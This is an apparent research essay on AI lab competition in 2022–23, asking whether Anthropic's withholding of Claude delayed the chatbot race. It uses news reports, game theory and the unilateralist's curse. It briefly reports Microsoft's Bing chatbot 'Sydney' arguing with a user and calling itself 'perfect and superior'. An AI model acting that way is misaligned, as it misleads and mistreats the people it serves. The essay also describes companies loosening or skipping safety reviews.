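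Word of a model can also spread through demonstrations, because companies have to show investors and partners what they are paying for. In October 2022, Heath reports, Brockman planned to show a model to Patrick Collison, the head of the payments company Stripe, and to ask whether he would invest on condition that he did not fund competing labs. That same month, OpenAI's leaders were arguing about early backer Reid Hoffman's decision to start a rival lab. Investors moved between labs much as employees did. Anthropic had investors too, and its crowdworkers had been talking to its assistant for months, so people outside its staff knew about the system.

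A rumour of this kind can create more pressure than the facts justify. A rival learns that a strong system exists, but not necessarily that its developer has decided to wait. Suppose OpenAI thought there was some probability *p* that Anthropic would launch first, that coming second would cost it *L*, and that launching early would cost it *C*. Launching early would look worthwhile if:

*p* × *L* > *C*

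If OpenAI expected coming second to hurt it twenty times as much as launching early, a 6% chance of being beaten would be enough to justify launching. OpenAI's staff expected few users and modest consequences, so they thought *C* was small. Worrying that Anthropic might be about to launch would therefore have been reason enough to go first.

OpenAI, the competitor whose reaction Anthropic feared, had apparently heard about Claude, but the public knew about neither chatbot and so could not ask either company to slow down. Nor could most of OpenAI's own directors. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who later dismissed Altman, testified that his failure to tell the board about ChatGPT was among the reasons for his dismissal.

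A public statement might have worked better. DeepMind announced Sparrow in September 2022 and made clear that it was far from being a product, and none of the accounts of OpenAI's decision mention Sparrow as a reason to hurry. Anthropic could have said that it had a chatbot and did not intend to release it first. But OpenAI might not have believed a promise that Anthropic could break at any time, and the announcement would have told every other lab about Claude. OpenAI may have ignored Sparrow simply because Google had a reputation for moving slowly.

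In the March 2023 discussion, the commenter who had praised Anthropic answered the point about the leak by saying that OpenAI could have felt pressure from Anthropic even though Anthropic had shown restraint. The commenter ranked a lab's choices by how much they speed up AI development, from least to most: building nothing, building a system in complete secrecy, building one that competitors find out about, promoting one with public demos, and releasing one. The commenter added that the decision to release ChatGPT was OpenAI's.

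That is a fair defence of Anthropic's intentions, and it puts responsibility for the launch in the right place, but it is a weaker defence of the plan. Another participant pointed out that an action can be very harmful even when worse ones were available, and a third that information about a lab's models was going to leak anyway. Anthropic's founders knew OpenAI well and should have expected some word of Claude to reach it. If Anthropic withheld Claude to avoid alarming competitors, the plan depended on more secrecy than the company was likely to achieve.

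### How likely is each version?

People at OpenAI very likely knew that Anthropic had a capable chatbot. The published papers alone make it almost certain that its researchers did, and Reuters' four sources say the news reached Altman too. It is not known whether anyone at OpenAI had seen Claude itself.

The rumour probably did bring the launch forward, though this is less certain. Named and anonymous witnesses agree that OpenAI feared a competitor would launch first, and the sudden two-week deadline is consistent with that, but only anonymous sources identify the competitor as Anthropic. A November 2022 message naming Anthropic, or a plain answer from Altman or Schulman, would settle the question. Until then, the best reading is that OpenAI already had other reasons to launch and the rumour affected the timing.

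Claude probably did not shape ChatGPT's design in any important way. OpenAI had its own training method, chat interface and testers before it heard the rumour. The person who suggested that a demo inspired the project was guessing, and thought the guess was probably wrong.

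## What did the labs that had waited do after ChatGPT's launch?

Google changed its plans within two weeks of ChatGPT's release and had opened its own chatbot to the public by late March 2023. Anthropic tested Claude with a few business partners over the winter and offered it to other organisations in March. According to Google's internal documents, Google hurried because of ChatGPT. The evidence that Anthropic did the same is less direct. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had started planning its chatbot months before ChatGPT came out.

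### How fast ChatGPT grew

On 1 February 2023, analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly active users in January, faster than any consumer application before it (Hu, *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*). About 13 million people visited the site each day in January, more than twice as many as in December.

UBS's figure was an outside estimate based partly on web-traffic data from the analytics company Similarweb, according to Similarweb's *ChatGPT Tops 25 Million Daily Visits* (2023). AI Business' *ChatGPT may be fastest-growing app of all time, UBS Says*, whose writer had seen the research note, gives the number as 123 million, and calls it "monthly active users" in one place and "monthly unique visitors" in another. These are different measures, because someone who opens the site on a phone and a laptop may count as two visitors, and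 someone who looks once and never comes back is hardly an active user. The note also put growth over the previous month at 116%, which implies about 57 million visitors in December.

ChatGPT very probably had tens of millions of users by the end of January. Its growth record is less certain, because UBS compared visitors to a website with monthly users of apps such as TikTok and Instagram. The UBS estimate also came too late to have alarmed Google, which had already reacted in December.

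### Google's "code red"

Grant and Metz reported in the New York Times in December 2022 that Google's management had declared a "code red" in response to ChatGPT. A memo and an audio recording they obtained showed that Pichai had upended the work of numerous groups to respond to the threat. Google reassigned staff to build and release AI products before its annual conference in May. Some of them came from Trust and Safety, the department that handles abuse of Google's services.

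Google's plans changed quickly. The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) reports that Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, called in four employees on a Friday before Christmas. They had spent weeks preparing slides for an executive meeting on the safety of Google's products, and Walker told them to make new ones because the company's agenda had changed in nine days. If the nine days began with ChatGPT's launch, that Friday was 9 December.

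The Advanced Technology Review Council, a panel of senior executives that included Walker and Dean, held the meeting. Jen Gennai, who ran the group responsible for upholding Google's AI principles, attended and described it to her staff in a recording. She said Walker had told the executives that AI was "the company priority" and that they should fast-track projects, according to The New York Times' *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. Some executives answered that they would keep to their safety standards. Pichai and Dean defended Google's caution to employees in the same month that Pichai was reducing it.

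Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had given up their daily roles in 2019. Pichai brought them back for several meetings in December 2022, where they approved plans and suggested ways to add chatbot features to the search engine. The New York Times' *Google calls in help from Larry Page and Sergey Brin*, from January 2023, attributes this to two unnamed people and says the meetings were about ChatGPT. It also describes a slide presentation of Google's plans to unveil more than 20 products in 2023.

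The same slides are the best evidence that Google loosened its reviews. *Google will recalibrate the risk of releasing AI*, a forum post, quotes the main passages from the newspaper's report. Google had set up a fast track called the "Green Lane", which pushed the employees who checked products for fairness and ethics to approve them sooner. Google would also look for ways to let product teams review their own products, and would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted. Accuracy and safety remained priorities for the planned demonstration of a search chatbot, but for other products Google would try to limit hateful, dangerous or false output rather than prevent it.

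Google scored products in several categories before release. Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) reports that in December 2022 Gennai told her group a product might need only "80, 85 percent" on fairness, the company's term for reducing bias, instead of 99%. Child safety still required 100%. The article also reports that leaders expected the public to forgive a product's faults if Google called it an "experiment". Nobody outside Google can say how much more bias a user would meet at 85% than at 99%. But Google lowered a written standard within weeks of a rival's launch and because of it, which is what Anthropic had said it feared.

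Some people at Google thought the old process had been too slow. Before the code red, engineers sometimes had trouble getting access to the company's own best models, and a former employee told Bloomberg that they often experimented with other companies' models first. Others said that Google had done enough safety checks.

Meta was also under this pressure. In January, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) carried a report, based on interviews with six current and former Google and Meta employees, that Meta staff were circulating memos urging faster approval of AI products.

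### Bard

Pichai announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA, on 6 February 2023. In *An important next step on our AI journey*, he said that selected testers would use it first and the public would get access "in the coming weeks". He linked the announcement to Google's decision six years earlier to reorganise around AI, a calmer account than the one in the company's slides.

In Google's advertisement for Bard, the chatbot was asked what to tell a nine-year-old about discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope. It answered that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but a European telescope in Chile had done that in 2004. Reuters pointed out the error shortly before a Google presentation on 8 February, and Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value that day, according to Coulter and Bensinger's *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs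 answer in ad*.

Coulter and Bensinger attributed the $100 billion loss to Google's presentation as well as to the wrong answer. The presentation failed to impress investors and gave no details of how or when Bard would become part of the search engine. Microsoft had shown its new version of Bing the day before, and Microsoft's shares rose about 3%. Investors seem to have been punishing Google for being behind as well as for being wrong, so the loss doesn't prove that Google's executives had been right to say errors would hurt Google more than OpenAI.

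Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, said that Google had rushed the announcement because it was scrambling to catch up. Google's reply also suggested that it had rushed. A spokesperson said the error showed the importance of rigorous testing, "something that we're kicking off this week" with outside testers, so Google had advertised Bard's answers before that testing began.

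Employees who tried Bard also reported problems. One said that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and another that its answers about scuba diving could cause serious injury or death. In February someone posted an internal message asking Google not to launch Bard, and nearly 7,000 people viewed it. In March two reviewers on Gennai's team recommended blocking the release. According to two people who spoke to The New York Times, Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks.

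Gennai disputed this. She said she had corrected mistakes in the document, added further risks and passed it to senior leaders, who decided to go ahead with a limited launch. She also said the reviewers had no say over whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment. A similar label had affected OpenAI's launch, where staff were more comfortable with known faults because ChatGPT was called a "research preview".

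On 21 March, Google opened a public waiting list for Bard (Fortune, 2023), six weeks after the selected testers had got access. Google sped up its approval process and went ahead against its reviewers' advice. It is harder to establish whether it also spent less time testing Bard than it would otherwise have done, because no earlier schedule has come to light and LaMDA, the underlying model, was nearly two years old. Alphabet's other chatbot, DeepMind's Sparrow, never got its planned beta.

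### Microsoft's investment and Bing Chat

Microsoft announced its new investment in OpenAI, worth up to $10 billion, in the last full week of January 2023. According to documents Kahn saw, Microsoft would receive 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its total investment of $13 billion, and then 49% until it had made a profit of $92 billion. OpenAI was far from making such profits, but it expected ChatGPT to attract customers, and it forecast revenue of $200 million for 2023 and $1 billion for 2024.

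The link between the investment and ChatGPT's success is based on timing. OpenAI was already raising money when it launched the chatbot, so the launch can't have started the negotiations, though it may have made them easier. Investors were certainly keen by January, when they wanted more shares than OpenAI's founders, executives and employees were offering in a separate sale.

Bing's chatbot also had origins before ChatGPT's launch. Jordi Ribas, who ran search and AI at Microsoft, wrote that OpenAI had shown the company a model much more powerful than GPT-3.5 in the summer of 2022, and that this prompted the work on Bing (reported in Windows Central's *Microsoft shares the secret sauce behind its Prometheus model*). By then, Nadella was pushing every product team to adopt AI. In October 2022, before ChatGPT's launch, Microsoft began to break up one of its largest AI ethics teams. It laid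 off the remaining members in mid-March 2023, although Natasha Crampton, its head of responsible AI, said that hundreds of other employees still worked on ethics.

ChatGPT may still have made Microsoft less careful. The New York Times concluded that its success had made Microsoft and Google more willing to take risks, based on internal documents and accounts from fifteen current and former employees of the two companies. In March 2023 Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote to colleagues that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about things the company could fix later. He thought the first company to introduce a product would win in the long run, even if it was sometimes only weeks ahead.

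Microsoft unveiled the new Bing on 7 February, and its chatbot soon gave users rude and aggressive replies. In response, Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges and each user to fifty a day, according to Windows Central's *New Bing's 'Sydney' personality was secretly in testing for years by Microsoft*.

Microsoft had been warned about its chatbot's behaviour a week before ChatGPT's launch. On 23 November 2022, a user in India complained on a Microsoft forum that a Bing chatbot had argued with him and declared itself "perfect and superior". Willison drew attention to the post the following February in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*. Microsoft then confirmed that it had been testing a chatbot codenamed Sydney in India since late 2020, using earlier models, and that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing. Fortune (2023) reported that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the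 industry, told readers of his newsletter that he had at first suspected a hoax and could not believe that Microsoft had known about such behaviour in November and "powered through".

Microsoft also skipped a safety review for at least one test in India. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint board that was supposed to approve new models before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in 2024 that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. Microsoft denied this, then confirmed it after the New York Times published the story (reposted with the correction by The Lowdown Blog, 2024). Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* cites a 2026 New Yorker investigation that found OpenAI had advised against the test.

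Microsoft's skipped review is the clearest case of a company bypassing a check, because Microsoft admitted it. But it is weak evidence about ChatGPT's effects. The test took place in 2022, and if the November complaint came from it, Microsoft had skipped the review before ChatGPT was public.

Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, defended the Bing launch in February 2023 by saying, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes this as an example of companies testing on the public. OpenAI made the same argument for iterative deployment. But the behaviour that embarrassed Microsoft had already appeared in a limited test, so Microsoft did not need a wider release to find it.

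### Claude's closed tests and release

Anthropic began letting outside companies use Claude in a closed beta in late 2022, then tested it quietly with partners, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches Claude, a Chatbot To Rival OpenAI's ChatGPT*. The partners included the search engine DuckDuckGo, the question-and-answer site Quora and Notion, which makes software for notes and documents. Quora offered Claude through its chatbot app, Poe, so some ordinary users had talked to it before its formal release.

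No published account gives the day the closed tests started. The date matters because Amodei said in 2026 that Anthropic had waited for another company to release a chatbot before releasing its own. If the tests began in December, they fit his account well. If they began in October or early November, Anthropic was already moving toward selling Claude when ChatGPT appeared, and ChatGPT affected only how quickly it did so.

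It is also unclear whether ChatGPT prompted Google's investment in Anthropic. Google agreed in late 2022 to invest about $300 million for roughly 10% of the company, on condition that Anthropic spent the money on Google's cloud computing service, according to Financial Times reporting quoted in *Google invests $300mn in artificial intelligence start-up*. The deal did not become public until 3 February 2023, when Google announced a partnership with Anthropic (Mollman, 2023). Journalists at the time described it as a response to ChatGPT, but none of the participants is on record as saying so. Anthropic also had another reason to want a new backer that winter, since FTX had just gone bankrupt. The deal gave Anthropic computing power that it could use to serve customers.

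Anthropic's *Introducing Claude* (2023) announced Claude's release on 14 March, the day OpenAI released GPT-4. Customers could use the full model or a faster, cheaper one called Claude Instant, through either a chat page or an API. They had to request access first, so the release was much more limited than ChatGPT's. Anthropic said that months of work with partners had let it test the system carefully, and no account from inside the company suggests that it cut this testing short.

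Six days earlier, Anthropic had said it was deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed. It is hard to check the release against that condition because Anthropic did not say how small the gap had to be or how it was measured, and stated the condition only after it had started deploying. One reader, in a discussion titled *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, took the wording to mean that Claude was still slightly ahead of anything the public could use. The same reader had heard from an Anthropic employee that the company wanted to be near the front in capabilities, so that its research stayed relevant, but not at the very front, where it might speed up a race.

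ChatGPT had narrowed the gap, because the public had no comparable chatbot before it, and GPT-4 then probably closed the gap. Microsoft had been offering technology based on GPT-4 through Bing since February, so a stronger model was very likely already in public use by the time customers could apply for Claude. By that measure, Anthropic easily kept to its condition. It nevertheless called Claude "state-of-the-art" in its announcement, as companies commonly do when marketing a product.

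## Did holding back slow the race?

By the time Claude reached customers in March 2023, the race that Anthropic had hoped to avoid was under way. Holding back Claude and Sparrow could still have delayed its start, slowed it once it began, or given people time for safety work they would not otherwise have done. A delayed start is the easiest to check, because the dates limit how long the delay could have been.

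### How many months were at stake

Anthropic could have delayed the race by at most the time between when it could have released Claude and when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic says it had a first version of Claude in spring 2022, up to eight months before ChatGPT, while Perrigo reports that Amodei decided to hold it back about three months before ChatGPT's release. Eight months is an overestimate, because it assumes Anthropic would have launched Claude as soon as training finished, without testing it.

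In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an on-stage interview in 2025, Amodei said Anthropic had delayed Claude's release by "roughly six months". Claude was released on 14 March 2023, so a six-month delay would have begun in mid-September 2022, eleven weeks before ChatGPT. Only those eleven weeks could have postponed the race, because the rest of the delay came after it had begun. Eleven weeks is close to Perrigo's three months, and roughly matches the "few months" that Amodei claimed in 2026. DeepMind could have postponed the race by about as long, since it announced Sparrow ten weeks before ChatGPT.

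The decision was less likely to affect the pace of the technology. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by about August 2022 and already planned to release it early the next year. ChatGPT mostly changed how much other companies spent on language models and how urgently they worked on them. Karen Hao concluded in her history of OpenAI that, even in Silicon Valley, other companies and investors began spending without limit on larger models only after ChatGPT came out. If a public release of Claude would have had the same effect, Google's code red and the spending that followed would have started roughly eleven weeks earlier.

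Waiting can also make progress more abrupt for the public, because labs keep improving their models in private and a longer wait means a bigger jump at launch. If OpenAI had waited for GPT-4, most people would have started with it, never having used anything like GPT-3.5. This is a good argument against waiting for years, but a delay of eleven weeks makes the jump only slightly bigger.

People disagree about what the wait achieved. Amodei thinks it bought the world useful months. A sceptic can reply that it made no difference because another lab would have launched a chatbot anyway, and Pichai's recollections of Google's plans partly support that view. The forum commenter who suspected a leak in March 2023 thought Claude might have prompted ChatGPT's launch, in which case the plan backfired. Another criticism, which draws on what Amodei himself has said, is that a cautious lab loses influence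 over the industry it wants to make safer by going second.

### Would another lab have launched anyway?

NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too* reports that in October 2025 Pichai said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". He added that the chatbot still had many problems in 2022 and that people would not have accepted it from Google in that state. He was speaking three years later and had an interest in suggesting that Google had been close behind.

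Evidence from the time suggests that Google was less eager. In December 2022, Pichai and Dean were still defending the company's caution to its staff. Early in 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, took a similar view, arguing, in Popular Science's summary, that Google and Meta could release such tools but chose not to.

OpenAI was more likely to start a race, because it already planned to release chatbots with GPT-4 in early 2023. A race would very probably have begun by that spring even if Anthropic had never built Claude. But Amodei claims only that holding Claude back delayed the race by a few months, and no other lab started one during the eleven weeks in question. So his claim is wrong only if a public Claude would have attracted little notice.

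The race may not have depended on any one lab, because, as Leike pointed out to Heaven, developers could already use much the same models. Altman said in StrictlyVC's *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview* (2023) that he had expected some developer to build a chatbot on them. OpenAI kept urging people to try, and built one itself when nobody quite managed it.

If any competent developer could have built ChatGPT, Anthropic's restraint removed only one of many candidates. Popular Science counted more than 300 other tools based on GPT-3, most of them for businesses. But in the months before ChatGPT, OpenAI was already selling developers what they needed to build a chatbot, and nobody made one that caught on, which is evidence that a successful chatbot was not inevitable. OpenAI was partly responsible, because for a long time its rules barred developers from offering many kinds of open-ended chatbot.

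### The chatbots that did not start a race

The public could talk to several chatbots in 2022 before ChatGPT, and none of them led Google to declare a code red. Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to people in the United States in August. Character.AI, which Shazeer and De Freitas had founded after leaving Google, opened a test version in September. Meta put Galactica online in mid-November.

Meta had designed BlenderBot 3 mainly for casual conversation, so people had little reason to use it for work. Reporters soon got it to criticise Meta's chief executive and repeat false claims about the 2020 US election. Character.AI let people talk to imitations of famous or fictional characters, and it attracted a devoted audience who used it for entertainment.

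Galactica was more ambitious, since Meta meant it to help scientists. Ross Taylor, who worked on it, later admitted that his overstretched team had released "a base model without checks" (quoted in Willison 2023). A base model is trained only to predict text, without human feedback. The team wanted to learn what scientific questions people would ask, partly so it could later train the model on them. It relied on four disclaimers to warn users about false answers. But journalists asked Galactica about other subjects, and Meta withdrew it after three days.

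ChatGPT combined things that the others had only in part. OpenAI had used RLHF to make it helpful with a wide range of tasks, from essays to computer code. It was free and simple to use, and OpenAI kept it online when it made mistakes. Two months after its launch, it had more than 30 million users, according to two people familiar with the figures. In *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, Willison considered this number much more reliable than the widely quoted estimate of 100 million.

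However, people at OpenAI could not fully explain ChatGPT's success. Leike told Heaven that he would love to know what was driving it, adding, "honestly, we don't understand". Altman said in January 2023 that he had thought about it a lot and didn't know why people were so surprised. It is therefore hard to predict how a public Claude would have done.

Claude shared ChatGPT's most important advantage. Anthropic had trained it with human feedback to help with almost any task, which made it much more like ChatGPT than like BlenderBot 3 or Galactica. But in mid-2022 it was a bot inside Slack, the workplace messaging service, according to Summify's summary of a 2025 podcast interview with Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown. The summary gives two reasons for holding Claude back: uncertainty about its effect on society and underdeveloped "serving infrastructure", the systems that run a model for large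 numbers of users.

Anthropic's three main explanations leave out the lack of infrastructure. The summary of what Brown said is automatic and may distort it, but a shortage is plausible for a company with about 50 employees, since ChatGPT overloaded the servers of OpenAI, which was larger. If Anthropic had released Claude to the public in September 2022, it would probably have had a waiting list, as it did the following March. Far fewer people could have tried it, and it might never have become a craze.

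Other labs would still have noticed a public release of Claude. If a rumour about Claude was enough to hurry OpenAI, a release would have hurried it more. Releasing Claude would therefore probably have started a race between OpenAI and Anthropic, but it is much less certain that it would have alarmed Google's executives or attracted investors as quickly as ChatGPT did.

### Amodei's prisoner's dilemma

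Amodei compared his decision to the prisoner's dilemma when he spoke to Perrigo. In this thought experiment from game theory, two prisoners must each decide whether to betray the other or stay silent. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they both betray than if they both stay silent. Amodei saw the same pattern in AI, where the market rewards companies for taking risks and punishes them for acting responsibly.

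The table below applies the idea to Anthropic and one rival. The numbers are invented and show how much each lab values each outcome, with Anthropic's number first.

| | Rival waits | Rival launches |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic waits | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Anthropic launches | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Anthropic does better by launching, whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival waits, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival launches. The rival faces the same choice, so both launch and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had waited. In November 2022 Anthropic waited and OpenAI launched, which gave Anthropic 0, the worst result in the table.

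The prisoner's dilemma comparison explains the commercial pressure on Anthropic to launch, but it fits badly with Amodei's reason for waiting. In a prisoner's dilemma, a rival does better by launching whether or not Anthropic does, so Anthropic can't prevent a race by waiting. But Amodei feared that releasing Claude would "kick off" a race, which implies that rivals might have held back for as long as Anthropic did.

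Changing both 5s to 2 better represents what he feared. Each lab now prefers to wait if the other waits, because 3 is more than 2, and to launch if the other launches, because 1 is more than 0. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which waiting is sensible if each lab trusts the other to wait.

OpenAI had no particular reason for such trust. Anthropic held back until another company launched, then launched too. This resembles a well-known strategy for repeated games, in which a player cooperates until the other player stops. The strategy encourages cooperation only if the other player can see it, and Anthropic had not announced that it was waiting. OpenAI would have taken a rumour that Anthropic had a strong chatbot as a sign that Anthropic was preparing to launch.

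The labs' situation differed from the prisoners' in other ways. At least four companies had capable chatbots, and each could watch the others and change its decision the following week. Anthropic lost the lead by waiting, but it could still sell Claude later.

The biggest difference is that OpenAI may not have wanted everyone to wait. Altman and Schulman believed that releasing AI early was good for society. If OpenAI thought the world was better off with two public chatbots than with none, it had no dilemma, and it would not have changed its mind even if every other lab had promised to hold back.

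### When one launch is enough

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines what happens when well-meaning people disagree in this way and any of them can act alone. Some overestimate the benefits of acting and others underestimate them. Because one person's action is enough, the most optimistic person in effect decides for everyone, and a larger group is more likely to include someone far too optimistic. The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

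Suppose a launch would do harm, and each of *N* labs has the same probability *p* of wrongly judging it to be worthwhile. If the labs make their errors independently, the chance that at least one of them launches is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, an action has a true value of −1, and the errors in people's estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each person has about a 16% chance of wrongly deciding to act. The chance that at least one person acts is 40% with three people and about 50% with four. A lab can therefore be right about the danger and still make little difference by holding back.

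Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should be slower to act alone. They could share their reasoning, hold a vote or, if they can't communicate, imagine how a vote would go. They could also allow for error by acting only when the benefits look large. In one version of the model, a member of a group of four should go ahead only if the benefit appears at least as large as a typical error.

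If the leading labs had voted in autumn 2022 on whether to release a chatbot, OpenAI would probably have lost, since Anthropic, DeepMind and Google were all keeping their best chatbots from the general public. American microbiologists made a similar collective decision in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in California produced guidelines the following February. But the biologists could discuss their research with each other, whereas Anthropic could not have discussed Claude with other labs without revealing what it wanted to keep quiet. Bostrom and colleagues recognise this difficulty, noting that sharing the information may itself be the step in dispute.

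Their model assumes that everyone acts for the common good and that the result is the same whoever acts. But OpenAI also wanted to beat its competitors, which made a launch more likely than the model would predict. And a careful lab might have done less harm by launching first than a careless one would have.

The model also can't show whether launching ChatGPT was a mistake. If the launch did more good than harm, it was fortunate that several labs could go ahead without permission. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress began with individuals acting against the wishes of their contemporaries. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them would presumably have disagreed. But they add that people may simply remember the successes better. An online response, *The Unilateralist’s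 “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, bases its argument on their concession about progress.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much one lab can gain by abstaining, and how easily a rumour can undo that gain. Suppose four labs each have a 20% chance of launching a chatbot in any quarter, regardless of what the others do. The chance that none launches in a given quarter is 0.8⁴, or 41%, so the chance that at least one does is 59%. The average wait for the first launch is 1/0.59, or 1.69 quarters.

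| Invented case | Chance of a launch each quarter | Average wait for the first launch |
|---|---|---|
| Four labs, 20% each | 59% | 1.69 quarters |
| One lab abstains, the other three stay at 20% | 49% | 2.05 quarters |
| One lab abstains, and a rumour raises the other three to 25% | 58% | 1.73 quarters |

If one lab abstains, the first launch comes about a month later. The rumour cuts that delay by nine-tenths, to about three days. If the rumour raised the other labs' chances of launching above about 26%, the first launch would come sooner than if no lab had abstained.

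The example treats the four labs as equals, but Anthropic had a chatbot nearly ready. If its chance of launching had been 60% per quarter, holding back would have lengthened the average wait from 1.26 quarters to 2.05, or by about ten weeks. The same rumour would then have reduced that gain to about six weeks. Amodei's "few months" is therefore believable if Anthropic was by far the most likely lab to launch that autumn, but much less believable if several labs were about as likely to do so.

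### Did the plan backfire?

Whether holding back slowed the race depends on what Anthropic would have done instead. Roose reported in February 2023 that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4 early that year, along with a few chatbots. If a rumour about Claude led OpenAI to launch ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 instead, the race began a few months earlier than it would have if Anthropic had kept Claude completely secret or never built it. But if Anthropic had released Claude that September and people had taken to it, the race would have begun eleven weeks earlier still.

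Withholding Claude probably delayed the race compared with releasing it, even if OpenAI heard about the model. Building Claude is harder to defend on these grounds, because its existence may have started the race sooner. Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that safety research must not speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave careful researchers studying systems far behind the best ones. It was acknowledging the risk of a race and giving a reason to accept some of it.

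Bostrom and colleagues describe an earlier case in which a scientist broke his silence because he feared a rival. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium atoms could set off a chain reaction and cause an enormous explosion. He vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which led to the British bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. OpenAI may have made a similar mistake about Anthropic, which by its own account had no plans to launch first.

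Some of Anthropic's founders had also helped start the race before they left OpenAI. Hao reports that Amodei insisted on using all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer to train GPT-3, while some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually. GPT-3 then led researchers at Google and Meta to seek the resources to build their own large models. If that work brought chatbots forward by even a year, holding Claude back made up for only a small part of that time.

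### Safety work and regulation

A delay is more valuable if someone uses the time well. In March 2023, Anthropic listed safety research that included Constitutional AI, interpretability (trying to work out what is happening inside a model), and using language models to test other language models. The company did not credit the delay for any of this work.

Anthropic could probably have done most of the work with Claude on sale, because researchers can study a model while customers are using it. Some of the interpretability research didn't need Claude because it used small language models. In his interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that Anthropic had kept an interpretability team going for four years despite "fierce commercial competition" and the work's lack of commercial value. That reflects well on Anthropic's priorities, but it suggests that this research did not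 depend on keeping Claude private.

The delay probably helped Anthropic most by leaving its small staff free for research. It was less useful for learning how Claude would behave in public. Amodei said in the same interview that nobody truly knows what a model can do until a million people have it, which is very close to OpenAI's argument for releasing ChatGPT.

An earlier race might also have brought earlier regulation. Perrigo writes that ChatGPT "woke regulators up" to the danger that had worried Amodei for years, and Amodei testified before the US Senate in July 2023. If Anthropic had released Claude in September 2022 and it had caused the same excitement, politicians might have started responding eleven weeks sooner. The delay would then have postponed the race and the political response equally, and helped only with work that did not need public attention.

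But legislatures work slowly, and eleven weeks may have made no difference to when any law was passed. Anthropic's case for waiting also depends on how popular Claude would have been. The case is stronger if Claude would have been less popular than ChatGPT, because a chatbot with a long waiting list could have alarmed OpenAI without attracting much interest from politicians. The labs would then have been racing for longer before anyone tried to regulate them.

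### Influence over other labs

Amodei said in 2026 that waiting had been "very commercially expensive" and that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI, according to NDTV. Giving up the lead could have made the race more dangerous if the leading company sets the standards that others follow. OpenAI set an example by opening ChatGPT to everyone while its faults were still obvious, and Google released Bard as an "experiment" four months later. If Claude had come first, with a waiting list and more testing, rivals might have found it harder to justify moving faster.

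Anthropic later influenced its rivals without having the most popular chatbot. In 2023 it introduced a Responsible Scaling Policy, a promise not to release models above certain levels of ability until it had strong enough safeguards. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that other companies followed within a few months, and Perrigo confirms that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies.

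But publishing a policy is much easier for a rival than delaying a product, so this is weak evidence that Anthropic could have persuaded anyone to wait. Hassabis publicly urged DeepMind's competitors to slow down in January 2023, when his lab had no public chatbot, and none of them did. Having a popular chatbot might not have helped him, since it would have given OpenAI and Microsoft even more reason to try to catch up.

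## Does the decision show that Anthropic puts safety before profit?

Holding Claude back may have done little to slow the race, but it could still be good evidence that Anthropic puts safety before profit. If the company gave up a fortune for safety when it had about 50 employees, people have some reason to believe it when it promises to do so again. Many people who work on AI safety saw the decision this way. But Anthropic could have had other reasons to wait, and it has since become one of the most valuable companies in the world.

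### The case for a costly signal

Helen Toner, the OpenAI director who learned about ChatGPT from Twitter, co-wrote the best-known argument in Anthropic's favour. *Decoding Intentions*, which she published with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels in October 2023 for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines how governments and companies can convince others that they mean what they say about AI. A careless company can claim to put safety first as easily as a careful one, so the claim alone proves little. A costly signal is more convincing. The paper defines it as a statement or action that will harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially if they don't follow through.

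Imbrie, Daniels and Toner distinguish four kinds:

- **Tying hands:** the sender makes a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test its models.
- **Sunk costs:** the sender accepts the price from the start, for example by investing heavily in facilities for testing AI.
- **Instalment costs:** the sender will go on paying in the future, as when it agrees to continuing checks on how its data centres use their chips.
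- **Reducible costs:** the sender pays up front but can earn the money back, for example by investing in models that are easier to interpret.

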